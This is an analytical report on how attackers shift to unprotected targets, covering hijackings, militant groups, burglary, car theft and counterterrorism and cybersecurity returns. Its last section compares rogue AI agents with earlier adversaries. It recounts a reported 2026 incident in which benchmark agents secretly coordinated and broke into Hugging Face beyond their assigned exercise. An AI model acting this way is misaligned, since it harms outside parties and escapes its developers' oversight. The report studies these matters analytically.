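Game theorists assume that attackers respond to defences. Economists and criminologists have tested this against records of hijackings, bombings, burglaries and car thefts. They find that some attackers move to unprotected targets, but seldom all of them, and that crime sometimes falls at unprotected places too.

Displacement is the movement of attacks from a protected target to another target, place, time or method. Its cost to society depends on the displaced share, which is the fraction of the loss prevented at the protected target that reappears elsewhere:

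Ratio for society = ratio at the protected target × (1 − displaced share)

If a measure returns 6:1 at the protected target but half of the prevented loss falls on the neighbours instead, the ratio for society is 3:1. The measure breaks even when the displaced share is 83%. If the protection also helps the neighbours, the displaced share is negative and the ratio for society is higher than 6:1.

### Hijackings and embassies

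Airports in the United States installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. To find out what terrorists did instead, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicts the count for each type from earlier counts of all types, so it can detect when one type falls as another rises. They also tested whether the counts shifted after each of six government policies began.

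After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) rose. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that kidnappings and other complicated attacks replaced hijackings roughly one for one.

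That would be a displaced share of about 100% if all attacks did the same harm, but they don't. If guards prevent ten attacks that would each have killed one person, and the attackers carry out five others that each kill three, the number of attacks halves while deaths rise from ten to 15. Sandler thinks something like this happened when terrorists began to attack people instead of facilities. In an account from the US National Science Foundation, he concludes that there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. Attackers' switching can also reduce harm, since a kidnapping usually puts fewer people at risk than an airliner hijacking. An analyst needs to know the harm done by the new attacks as well as their number.

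Many hijackers were not terrorists. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* covers hijackings before 1986 by people with a range of motives. New attempts became less likely once passengers had to pass metal detectors and police. Someone who wanted a free flight to another country had little reason to switch to kidnapping.

The evidence on terrorism is thin. Governments introduced counter-terrorism policies once, while much else was changing, so there is no similar case without them for comparison. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The review accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and treats displacement as possible. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of programme ratings, lists airport screening as "Promising" based on hijackings alone, so the rating does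 not account for other attacks that would-be hijackers may have turned to instead.

Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, studied changes in targets rather than methods. They estimated from the data when the average rates of attacks on officials, the military, businesses and private individuals changed. As governments protected officials and soldiers better, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more. They also found that terrorists' tastes and sponsors had changed over the period, so better protection explains only part of the shift.

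### Armed groups that studied the defences

Jackson and colleagues' *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (RAND, 2007) uses published records and interviews to trace how Palestinian militant groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom responded to defensive technology. They changed their own procedures or technology, moved elsewhere, or attacked the defences. They often still hit the original target. In all four conflicts, for instance, they used attackers who did not fit the profile that guards were looking for.

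Militants responded to Israel's barriers in several of these ways. They used disguises, ladders, tunnels and stolen cars with Israeli number plates to get past the barriers, and fired homemade rockets over them. Rocket attacks rose from about 94 in 2003 to 308 in 2004.

Israel's barrier around the West Bank can't explain all of the rise in rocket attacks, because militants fired the rockets only from the Gaza area, which already had a fence when Israel began the new barrier. The rockets were also very inaccurate, so 214 more rocket attacks are not equivalent to 214 bombings. Jackson and colleagues judge that Israel's barriers, surveillance and raids together reduced the number and deadliness of attacks, at least in the short term.

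Defences vary in how hard they are to get round. IRA members could hamper sophisticated cameras by wearing baseball caps. To overcome fortified buildings, the IRA needed bigger bombs, which did more harm to the surrounding area and to people whose support it wanted. The Tamil Tigers decided against bigger bombs for that reason. Checking cars, weapons and buildings for tracking devices took up time that IRA members could have spent on attacks. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said that the technology had effectively brought the organisation to a standstill.

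Some dissident groups that broke away from the IRA went back to simpler methods because they could not make its more advanced ones work.

These cases probably overstate how often attackers succeed in adapting. Jackson and colleagues studied organisations that had lasted long enough to have a history of adapting, so a group that good defences stopped in its first year was less likely to be included. They also relied on public information, and acknowledge that some defences the groups never beat may still be secret.

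### Burglars, drug dealers and the next street

Criminologists have far more data than terrorism researchers because ordinary crime is common. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit with measures such as locks, lighting and barriers. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Crime seemed to have moved in 26% of these checks, and in 27% it also fell among people or places that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

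The 26% is how often reviewers saw signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* says that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could measure the size of the effect in only 13 studies, and where displacement occurred, it was smaller than the reduction in crime at the protected place.

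Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, examined whether extra patrols, crackdowns and similar police work push crime into nearby streets. Using data from 16 evaluations, they compared crime before and after the police work in the targeted area, the streets around it, and a similar area elsewhere. Crime usually fell in the targeted area, and in the surrounding streets it was at least as likely to fall as to rise. 3ie's evidence map, which grades reviews for policymakers, gives this one a low confidence rating. However, Braga and colleagues reached a similar result in 2012, when they combined 13 tests of policing in crime hotspots and found a small but statistically significant fall in crime nearby.

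Burglars and dealers have reasons not to move elsewhere. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said that they would look for another opportunity after a failed one. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Offenders also tend to work in places they know from daily life, where they can judge what is worth taking and who might see them. Working in an unfamiliar area takes more effort and is more uncertain.

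The European Crime Prevention Network's guide *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. Good locks and automatic lights remove the easy opportunities there, and many offenders will not look for opportunities elsewhere. Some may also stay put because other offenders control the alternative locations. In one American experiment, drug dealers and prostitutes gave researchers this as one of their reasons.

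Neighbours can benefit because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. After a burglary-prevention scheme in Liverpool, nearby homes that the scheme had not protected also had fewer burglaries.

A single evaluation can easily miss displacement, though. Suppose extra patrols cut burglaries in a district from 200 a year to 150, but all 50 moved to the surrounding streets, raising the count there from its usual 400 to 450. Chance alone often makes counts of that size differ by about 30 from one year to the next, so the rise would fail the usual test of statistical significance, while the fall from 200 to 150 would pass it. An evaluator could report a successful scheme with no significant displacement even though the patrols had prevented no burglaries.

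Combining studies, as Braga did, reduces this problem. Braga found that crime on nearby streets falls on average, whereas it would rise if burglars usually moved there. But it is much harder to detect thieves who move across the city or to a different one. If the 50 burglaries were spread over a city with 10,000 a year, they would add 0.5%.

The same difficulty affects one of the best studies of police and crime. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted round-the-clock police guards at every Jewish institution, so the guards' locations had nothing to do with car theft. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell a great deal in the immediate area of the guards and did not change appreciably beyond it. This is good evidence that visible guards deter thieves and that the thieves didn't all move to nearby streets, but it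 can't rule out a small increase in thefts spread across the city.

### Three ways to protect a car

Car theft gives the clearest comparison, because economists have studied the same crime under three kinds of protection.

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves can't avoid cars that have one because nothing on the outside shows which those are. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that theft fell sharply for all cars, equipped or not, after Lojack was introduced in American cities. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their working paper, three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

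Only around 2% of cars had Lojack, but that can be enough to worry people who handle many stolen cars. A workshop that strips 100 of them will receive two cars with Lojack on average, and has an 87% chance of receiving at least one, which can lead the police to the workshop. Police in Los Angeles broke up 53 such workshops with the help of Lojack.

Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas an additional device brought society 15 times what it cost. The owner and the insurer together received less than a tenth of that benefit, or under $1.50 per dollar spent. People therefore buy far fewer of these devices than would be best for society.

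In Mexico, unlike in the previous case, Lojack displaced some thefts to other states. Ford fitted it free to certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. Thieves still couldn't find the transmitter, but they knew which models had one. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and estimated that the risk of theft for equipped cars fell by 48%, or 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 22 a year, which means that 18% of the avoided thefts were displaced.

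He compared each group of cars with its own past, after allowing for local trends and the age of the cars. The usual method, comparing protected cars with unprotected ones, would have overstated the benefit because displaced thefts raise the count among unprotected cars. If the two groups had been the same size, it would have shown 119 + 22 = 141 fewer thefts, when the real reduction was 97. The weakness of his approach is that anything else that changed when Lojack arrived could look like an effect of Lojack.

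The estimate of displacement also changed a great deal between versions of the paper. A draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), put the fall in theft risk at 55% and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the prevented ones. If a measure returns 6:1 to the owners of protected cars, displacement of 18% of the prevented thefts reduces the return to society to 4.9:1, while displacement of most of them reduces it to less than 3:1. The evidence that some thefts moved is fairly good, but the 18% estimate is much less certain.

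The third measure is the electronic immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without the right key. The European Union required it in all new cars. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that it cut car theft by 40%, after allowing for thefts that moved to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700, so the rule paid for itself if a theft costs society more than that. In an earlier version, which used Dutch data for 1995 to 2008, they estimated a 50% reduction and a cost of about €1,500 per theft prevented, which they described as a fraction of the benefit.

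| | Hidden Lojack, United States | Lojack in known models, Mexico | Compulsory immobiliser, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Ayres and Levitt | Gonzalez-Navarro | Van Ours and Vollaard |
| Can thieves tell which cars have it? | No | Yes, by model and state | Roughly, by the car's age |
| Effect on equipped cars | Same fall as for other cars | 48% lower risk of theft | Part of an overall fall of 40% |
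| Effect on other cars | Fewer thefts | 22 more thefts a year | Already allowed for in the 40% |
| Return | $15 per additional dollar in high-crime areas | 97 fewer thefts a year overall | One theft prevented per €1,700 |

The compulsory rule also limits displacement over time, because each year owners scrap some older cars and buy new ones with immobilisers, leaving fewer easy targets. The rule is the closest real example of the company that protects all ten of its sites.

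### What makes displacement likely

Attackers can avoid protection only if they can tell where it is. Lojack reduced theft for everyone when thieves couldn't identify the equipped cars, but in Mexico, where they could, it pushed some thefts elsewhere. Burglar alarms, which owners usually advertise, also seem to divert some burglaries to homes without them, according to estimates in the dissertation *Alarming Behavior*, although their overall effect on society is probably still positive.

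Protecting some targets can also deter attacks on unprotected ones if attackers can't tell them apart. In Mexico, only about 40% of three-year-old cars of the equipped models still had the Lojack service, because owners had to pay about $100 a year after the first year. Thefts of these cars still fell by roughly as much as thefts of new ones, all of which had the service. Thieves apparently avoided the whole model because they couldn't tell which cars had lapsed.

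For attackers to switch targets, the alternative must also serve their purpose. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that Mexican thieves switched to other makes of car in the protected states. He suggests that many were stealing for parts, which would make the same model in another state a closer substitute than a different car on the same street. Hijackers who wanted hostages could take them in a building instead of on a plane. So the distance between two targets can be a poor guide to whether attackers will switch between them.

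The attacker's determination matters too. An opportunistic thief may walk past a locked car, but terrorists who have spent months planning an attack are less likely to give up. *Trends in Terrorism Targets* (ASIS, 2012) summarises a report by Jenkins and colleagues, who found that security sometimes led plotters to change the date or place, but that cameras were the only measure that led any of them to abandon the plan. Because the researchers studied plots, they would have missed anyone whom security discouraged before a plot began.

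Determined attackers also gather information. IRA members tested defences to see how the security forces reacted, and learned about police methods from the trials of captured members. It is therefore risky to apply the average result for burglary to an organised group, even though the evidence on burglary is much better. A defender facing capable opponents who can see the defences and have good alternatives should expect a displaced share well above the 18% in Mexico, though the terrorism studies are too weak to estimate that share.

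### Adaptation that takes years

Most evaluations of crime prevention follow offenders for only a short time after the measure begins. They also tend to look for displacement to nearby places and neglect other kinds. In Guerette and Bowers's review, only 5% of the checks looked for crimes that had moved to another time, and 14% to other targets. Offenders may also change methods in ways that don't show up in the records. If a thief breaks into a house to get the key to a car with an immobiliser, the data on car theft will include the stolen car but not the burglary.

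New attackers can also take the place of old ones. If police arrest a drug dealer while demand for drugs stays the same, another dealer may take over the corner months later. An evaluator who tracks only the original dealer, or who stops collecting data too soon, will miss the replacement.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that terrorist groups eventually find ways round most defensive technologies, and that a defence is most useful before they do. They studied how groups responded when a government introduced a technology, but not what happened when the government responded in turn. They recommend that cost–benefit analyses include the risk that attackers will defeat a defence.

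That risk can change the result even if no attack moves to another target. The earlier $18,000 measure has a benefit–cost ratio of 6.0 if it works for 50 years, 1.8 if attackers learn to defeat it completely after ten years, and 0.9 if they do so after five. An evaluator who studied only the first two years would have seen the full saving in all three cases.

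## What returns have been estimated for counterterrorism and computer security?

To compute a benefit–cost ratio for a defence against terrorists, an analyst needs to know how often they would attack without it, and nobody knows that. In a break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how often an attack would have to occur for the defence to pay for itself, then judges whether that frequency is believable.

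### Working backwards from the cost

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this method to the United States. By their count, domestic counterterrorism cost about $25 billion a year before September 11, 2001 and rose by about $75 billion a year over the following decade. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the rise, intelligence for $15 billion, and states and cities for $10 billion. The number of attacks needed to justify this is:

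Attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk that the spending removes)

Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and a more alert public already remove 45% of the risk, and that the extra $75 billion removes another 50%. These assumptions favour the new spending, because governments usually buy the most cost-effective measures first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance, which costs far more, cut it by 15%.

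They put the loss from the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 at about $500 million. Three people died and hundreds were injured, and the four-day manhunt closed businesses and kept visitors away. Dividing $75 billion by half of $500 million gives 300 attacks a year. Here is the same calculation for other attacks, and for the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget, which Mueller and Stewart assume removes 90% of the risk:

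| Type of attack | Loss | Needed to justify $75 billion a year | Needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
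| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

These are the attacks that would happen with no counterterrorism at all. The extra $75 billion would have to stop half of them.

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the $75 billion was probably too much. They found 54 cases in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence inside the United States, killing 19 people in total. The FBI's budget is easier to defend, since some people would find one attack like 9/11 every 60 years plausible.

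The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 50%. An earlier article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), assumes 45% and finds that the spending would have to counter 167 attacks a year costing $1 billion each, compared with 150 at 50%. The $75 billion leaves out some costs to the public. One study Mueller and Stewart cite estimates that, because of airport security, enough short-haul passengers drive instead of fly to cause 500 or more extra traffic deaths a year.

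### What a quiet decade can rule out

Security spending probably doesn't explain why there have been so few Boston-sized attacks. Mueller and Stewart assume that all the security measures together remove 95% of the risk, so 5% of attacks should still succeed. If terrorists would otherwise have carried out 300 Boston-sized attacks a year, 15 a year would have succeeded, or 180 in twelve years. Among their 54 cases, Boston is the only completed attack whose losses they put that high.

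The check is much weaker for catastrophes. If three attacks on the scale of 9/11 would have been attempted every four years and 5% of them succeeded, there would be about one success every 27 years. The chance of seeing none in twelve years would be 64%, so their absence is weak evidence against that rate. The case for the spending therefore has to rest on rare, enormous attacks, and the lack of foiled plots on that scale is better evidence against it than the lack of successful ones. Officials often say that they have stopped plots they can't reveal. Mueller and Stewart reply that the police usually publicise their successes, and that the *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest received no examples when she asked officials for some, even in general terms.

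Insurance prices provide another estimate of the chance of attack. In 2009 the median yearly premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a yearly chance below one in 30,000. This may be too low for the places that matter most, because the federal government had agreed to bear part of insurers' terrorism losses and terrorists would not pick a median property.

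Mueller and Stewart accept that security may deter some people. They argue, though, that a dedicated terrorist would have little trouble finding another target, so security mainly deters the half-hearted. If they are right, the break-even formula needs the same correction for displacement as a benefit–cost ratio:

Attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed × (1 − displaced share))

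No study has measured that share well for terrorism, but at 50% the 300 Boston-sized attacks become 600.

The share of risk removed can also shrink as attackers adapt. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, points out that this shrinkage matters most for defences that are expensive to run. A detection system that costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of losses is no longer worth running once attackers' evasion cuts the losses it prevents by more than two-thirds. A defence can even become a liability, for instance when terrorists make false calls to a tip line to lure police into danger.

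### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The best-known use of these methods compares two defences against the same attack. After 9/11, the Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to fit hardened cockpit doors, and the government expanded its force of air marshals. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated the cost per life saved of each measure.

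Stewart and Mueller assume that without new security, hijackers would repeat 9/11 once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. Checks before boarding remove half of that risk. They divide the other half equally among cockpit doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, which gives each 16.7%. But they estimate that marshals are on only 10% of flights, so the marshals' contribution falls to 1.67%.

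| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.7% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| 9/11-sized attacks needed to break even | 1 every 830 years | 1 every 4 years |

US regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The doors easily meet that standard, but the marshals do not. The last row uses the $200 billion estimate for 9/11, which includes damage and lost business as well as deaths. This estimate is more favorable to the marshals, but at one attack every ten years they still return only about 37 cents per dollar.

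The equal three-way split is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is far off. The doors would still be worth buying if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, and always worked when on board, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

Another advantage of the doors over most hardening is that every large airliner has one. The requirement covered more than 6,000 planes and foreign airlines flying to the United States, so hijackers could not simply choose an unprotected flight. Stewart and Mueller leave out the possibility that attackers turn to bombs instead, or that someone uses the door against the crew. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, and 150 people died.

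Stewart and Mueller (2013) later examined a cheaper mix of defences. It cuts the air marshals' $1.2 billion budget by three-quarters, doubles a programme that trains pilots to carry guns, and adds a second barrier to protect the cockpit while its door is open. The package costs about $860 million a year less. A Wired article on the same proposal puts the return on air marshals at less than ten cents per dollar. An article in the Sydney Morning Herald reports that hardening most buildings and bridges pays only if the threat is exceedingly high. This fits the game-theory result that hardening is a poor investment when there are many similar targets.

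### Estimating a ratio from the fall in attacks

Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008), in *The Challenge of Terrorism*, compared policies against transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, and tried to estimate their actual returns. They did this for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending money on global problems.

They found 34% fewer attacks a year in 2002–2006 than in 1990–2001, and credited the whole fall to the security measures introduced after 9/11. They estimated that transnational terrorism costs the world $83 billion in lost output over five years, so a 34% fall saves $28 billion. The smallest of their nine estimates of the extra security spending was $298 billion over the same period, for a return of just under ten cents per dollar. Adding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq raises the cost to about $726 billion and lowers the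 return to four cents.

| Policy | Assumed effect | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the policies adopted after 9/11 | 34% fewer attacks | 4 to 10 cents |
| More military action like the invasion of Afghanistan | 13% fewer attacks for two years | 5 to 12 cents |
| 25% more defensive spending | 25% fewer attacks | 28 to 30 cents |
| More cooperation between police forces and on terrorists' finances | One $1 billion attack prevented each year | $5 to $15 |

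Sandler and colleagues' estimate of the return on extra defensive spending is an upper limit because they assume, for the sake of argument, that no attacks move elsewhere. Lives saved hardly affect any of the benefit–cost ratios, including when each life is valued at $2 million. After 9/11, the number of attacks fell, but deaths rose by 67 a year because terrorists carried out deadlier attacks.

The benefits come almost entirely from the estimate of lost output, which is shaky. Sandler and colleagues multiply each affected country's economic growth that year by 0.048, so a fast-growing country seems to lose more to terrorism than a slow-growing one of the same size. They also estimate what would have happened without the spending by comparing two periods. If al-Qaeda would otherwise have attacked more often after 2001, the spending prevented more than they estimate.

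Their method also leaves out most of the value of preventing another 9/11. Continuing the existing policies falls about $270 billion short of breaking even over five years. They estimate that 9/11 cost $80 billion to $90 billion, so the policies would need to prevent about three more such attacks in that time to break even. Few people would believe they do, but preventing one every few decades would improve the benefit–cost ratio.

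The attractive return on police cooperation rests mostly on an assumption. Sandler and colleagues suppose that cooperation costing $65 million to $187 million a year would prevent one $1 billion attack a year, and they divide that benefit by the cost to get the ratio. The figures are more informative as a break-even result, which shows that cooperation pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 5 to 15 years, depending on its cost.

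Blomberg (2008), in *Perspective Paper on Transnational Terrorism Policies*, reviewed their work and made his own estimates. He found that existing policies return 7 to 15 cents per dollar, with the higher figure based on a different way of valuing the harm from terrorism. For cooperation, he used international agencies' actual spending and changes in attacks by groups the United Nations had targeted, which lowered the estimated return to between 26 cents and $1.06 per dollar. The two sets of estimates therefore agree that the large programmes return little, but differ by a factor of up to 60 on cooperation, the cheaper option.

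### Separating deterrence from protection

A single figure for risk reduction doesn't show how a measure might help. CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California that studies the economics of terrorism, describes a method by Richard John and colleagues that divides the benefit into three parts: fewer attempted attacks, a smaller chance that an attempt succeeds, and less harm when one does. John and colleagues applied the method to systems that protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles.

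An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year that terrorists fire a missile at an airliner, a 60% chance that it hits, and a loss of $20 billion if it does. The expected annual loss is $600 million. With the countermeasure, the chance of an attempt falls to 4%, the chance of a hit to 20% and the loss to $15 billion, so the expected loss is $120 million. The saving of $480 million divides like this:

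| Part of the benefit | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 1% × 60% × $20 billion | $120 million |
| Lower vulnerability | 4% × 40% × $20 billion | $320 million |
| Smaller consequences | 4% × 20% × $5 billion | $40 million |

The split depends partly on the order of calculation, but the $480 million total doesn't. Analysts need the split to correct for displacement, which affects each part differently. The $120 million from deterrence is a saving to society only if the terrorists give up. If they bomb a train instead and do as much damage, society loses that saving but keeps the rest.

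Farrow (2015), in *A comparison of key benefit estimation issues for natural hazards and terrorism*, focuses on endogenous risk, or risk that depends on what people do about it, and on whether to value protection before or after people know if disaster has struck. The expected loss averages damage after the event, but people may pay more than that beforehand to worry less. Fear could make this difference larger for terrorism than for floods. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure. This would raise the estimated cost of 9/11 by only about 10%, because loss of life accounts for $20 billion of the $200 billion total.

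### How much of an expected loss to spend on computer security

Companies face a similar question about computers. The standard model comes from the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published *The Economics of Information Security Investment* in 2002. A company has an expected annual loss E from breaches. Spending z on security lowers the chance that an attempted breach succeeds, with diminishing returns. One of the formulas they studied amounts to:

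Net benefit = E × (1 − e⁻ᵏᶻ) − z

Here k measures how effective the spending is. The company should spend until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens at:

z = ln(kE) / k

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE)/(kE). The expression ln(x)/x is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. That is the source of the well-known rule that a company should spend no more than 37% of its expected loss on security. Here are the results for a company that expects to lose $1 million a year:

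| How much each $100,000 cuts the remaining risk | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $949,000 | 1.0 |
| 24% | $368,000 | $368,000 | 1.7 |
| 50% | $279,000 | $144,000 | 3.1 |
| 90% | $136,000 | $43,000 | 7.0 |

The 37% is a ceiling. Most companies in the model should spend less, either because security doesn't work well enough to be worth much money or because it works so well that a little is enough. Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for two families of formulas and suggested that it might hold more widely, but Jan Willemson later constructed a case in which the best spending is 50% of the expected loss.

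The model also treats the chance of an attempted breach as fixed, as flood engineers treat the chance of a flood. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million to breaches, and a $500,000 system would send every attacker to a rival company. Buying the system saves the company the full $1 million, so spending 50% of the expected loss makes sense for it, although society gains nothing. The model's ceiling on spending fails here because the returns don't diminish smoothly. The attackers stay until the company is harder to breach than its rival, and then they all leave.

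*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) compares a company that treats hackers' effort as fixed with one that anticipates their response. The company that anticipates does better, unless the other company's estimate of the hackers' effort is close to the truth. The gap shrinks over time if the other company revises its estimate after each round of attacks. Computer attacks are frequent enough for this kind of learning, but attacks like 9/11 are not.

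### What security controls do to the number of incidents

Because attacks are frequent, researchers can also measure whether particular defences work. Woods and Seymour's review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collects such studies from academics and industry. Attack surface management, which means finding and closing the points where outsiders can reach a company's systems, was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly. Woods and Seymour found that how well a company carries out a measure matters more than whether it has the measure.

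In a study of Microsoft business accounts, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated that multi-factor authentication, which asks for something beyond a password, cuts the risk of an account being taken over by 99%. In the same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' cyber insurance claims with their answers to a security questionnaire. Companies that used multi-factor authentication everywhere it mattered were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. The two results are compatible, because the 99% applies only to protected accounts, and an attacker who can't get into one may find an old account without the protection or a flaw in the software.

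Marsh McLennan's figures for other measures are larger. Companies that automatically apply secure settings to their computers were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, and those that fix serious flaws within a week were about half as likely. But companies choose their own security, so differences like these can appear even when a measure does nothing. Suppose 1,000 well-run companies each have a 2% yearly chance of an incident and 1,000 badly run ones each have a 6% chance. If 80% of the well-run companies and 20% of the others buy a useless security product, the buyers will have an incident rate of 2.8% and the rest 5.2%, so the product will seem to cut the risk almost in half.

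Insurance data has further problems. Insurers see only the companies they agree to cover, and they often refuse those without basic protections. Clients fill in the security questionnaires themselves and have a reason to give answers that lower their premiums. Some companies also buy protection just after an attack, which makes the protection look less effective than it is.

Random assignment avoids most of this, though few companies allow it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, and randomly chose which groups would receive training when they clicked. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 2 percentage points less often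 than untrained ones. The experiment measured clicks, not breaches, but it suggests that a popular security measure does much less than its buyers expect.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Many people have terrible passwords and never lose any money. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, set out to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Their answer is that an attacker who goes after millions of people at once can't tailor the attack to each of them. The attack has to make a profit on average:

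Share of users who are vulnerable × gain from each victim > cost of trying each user

Suppose that 1% of a million users have their dog's name as a password, that an account yields $50, and that finding out a dog's name costs $1 in time and effort. An attacker would spend $1 per user to get an average of 50 cents back, so the attack loses money and nobody tries it. The 10,000 people with bad passwords are safe, even though any one of them would be easy to rob.

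These vulnerable users are safe because too few others are vulnerable for the attack to be profitable, so protecting one user helps the others instead of diverting attackers to them. But if the vulnerable share rises from 1% to 3%, or the cost of finding a name falls from $1 to 40 cents, the attack becomes profitable and every vulnerable user is suddenly exposed. An analyst who estimated the threat from earlier years' losses would have put it at zero.

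Treating the threat as fixed is a reasonable approximation for mass attacks that are already profitable, because the attackers try everyone anyway. It is a bad approximation for a person or company that someone has singled out, because an attacker who expects to gain $100,000 from a particular account has reason to spend days learning personal details, such as the name of the owner's dog.

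## How would a rogue AI agent differ from earlier adversaries?

Florêncio and Herley argued that many people with terrible passwords are safe only because attacking them costs too much. An AI agent could cut that cost and expose them all. Lower attack costs are one of several ways a rogue AI agent might differ from the thieves and terrorists that researchers have studied.

The table compares adversaries on the features that determine whether a benefit–cost ratio for floods also applies to them. The fifth column describes what investigators saw AI agents do in 2026, and the last column is conjecture about an agent that fully escapes its developer's control.

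| | Flood | Thief | Terrorist group | AI agents in 2026 (observed) | Future rogue agent (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes defences? | No | Only visible ones | Yes, and tests them | Yes, and tests them | Could study many sites at once |
| Cost of searching | Does not search | Time, effort and risk | Weeks or months of planning | Hours or days of computing, at the developer's expense | The price of computing |
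| Targets at once | Every site the water reaches | Usually one | Usually one, occasionally several | Hundreds of agents on one company | Anything from one to thousands |
| Speed of learning | Does not learn | Slow | Months or years | Hours, when agents could communicate | Copies share every discovery |
| What it wants | Nothing | Money or goods | Political effect | To finish a task or pass a test | Depends on its training |
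| Does fear of capture deter it? | No | Often | Sometimes | Little sign of it | It may hide from people who could shut it down |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. Some of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this.

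OpenAI then invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of one week, mostly from the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

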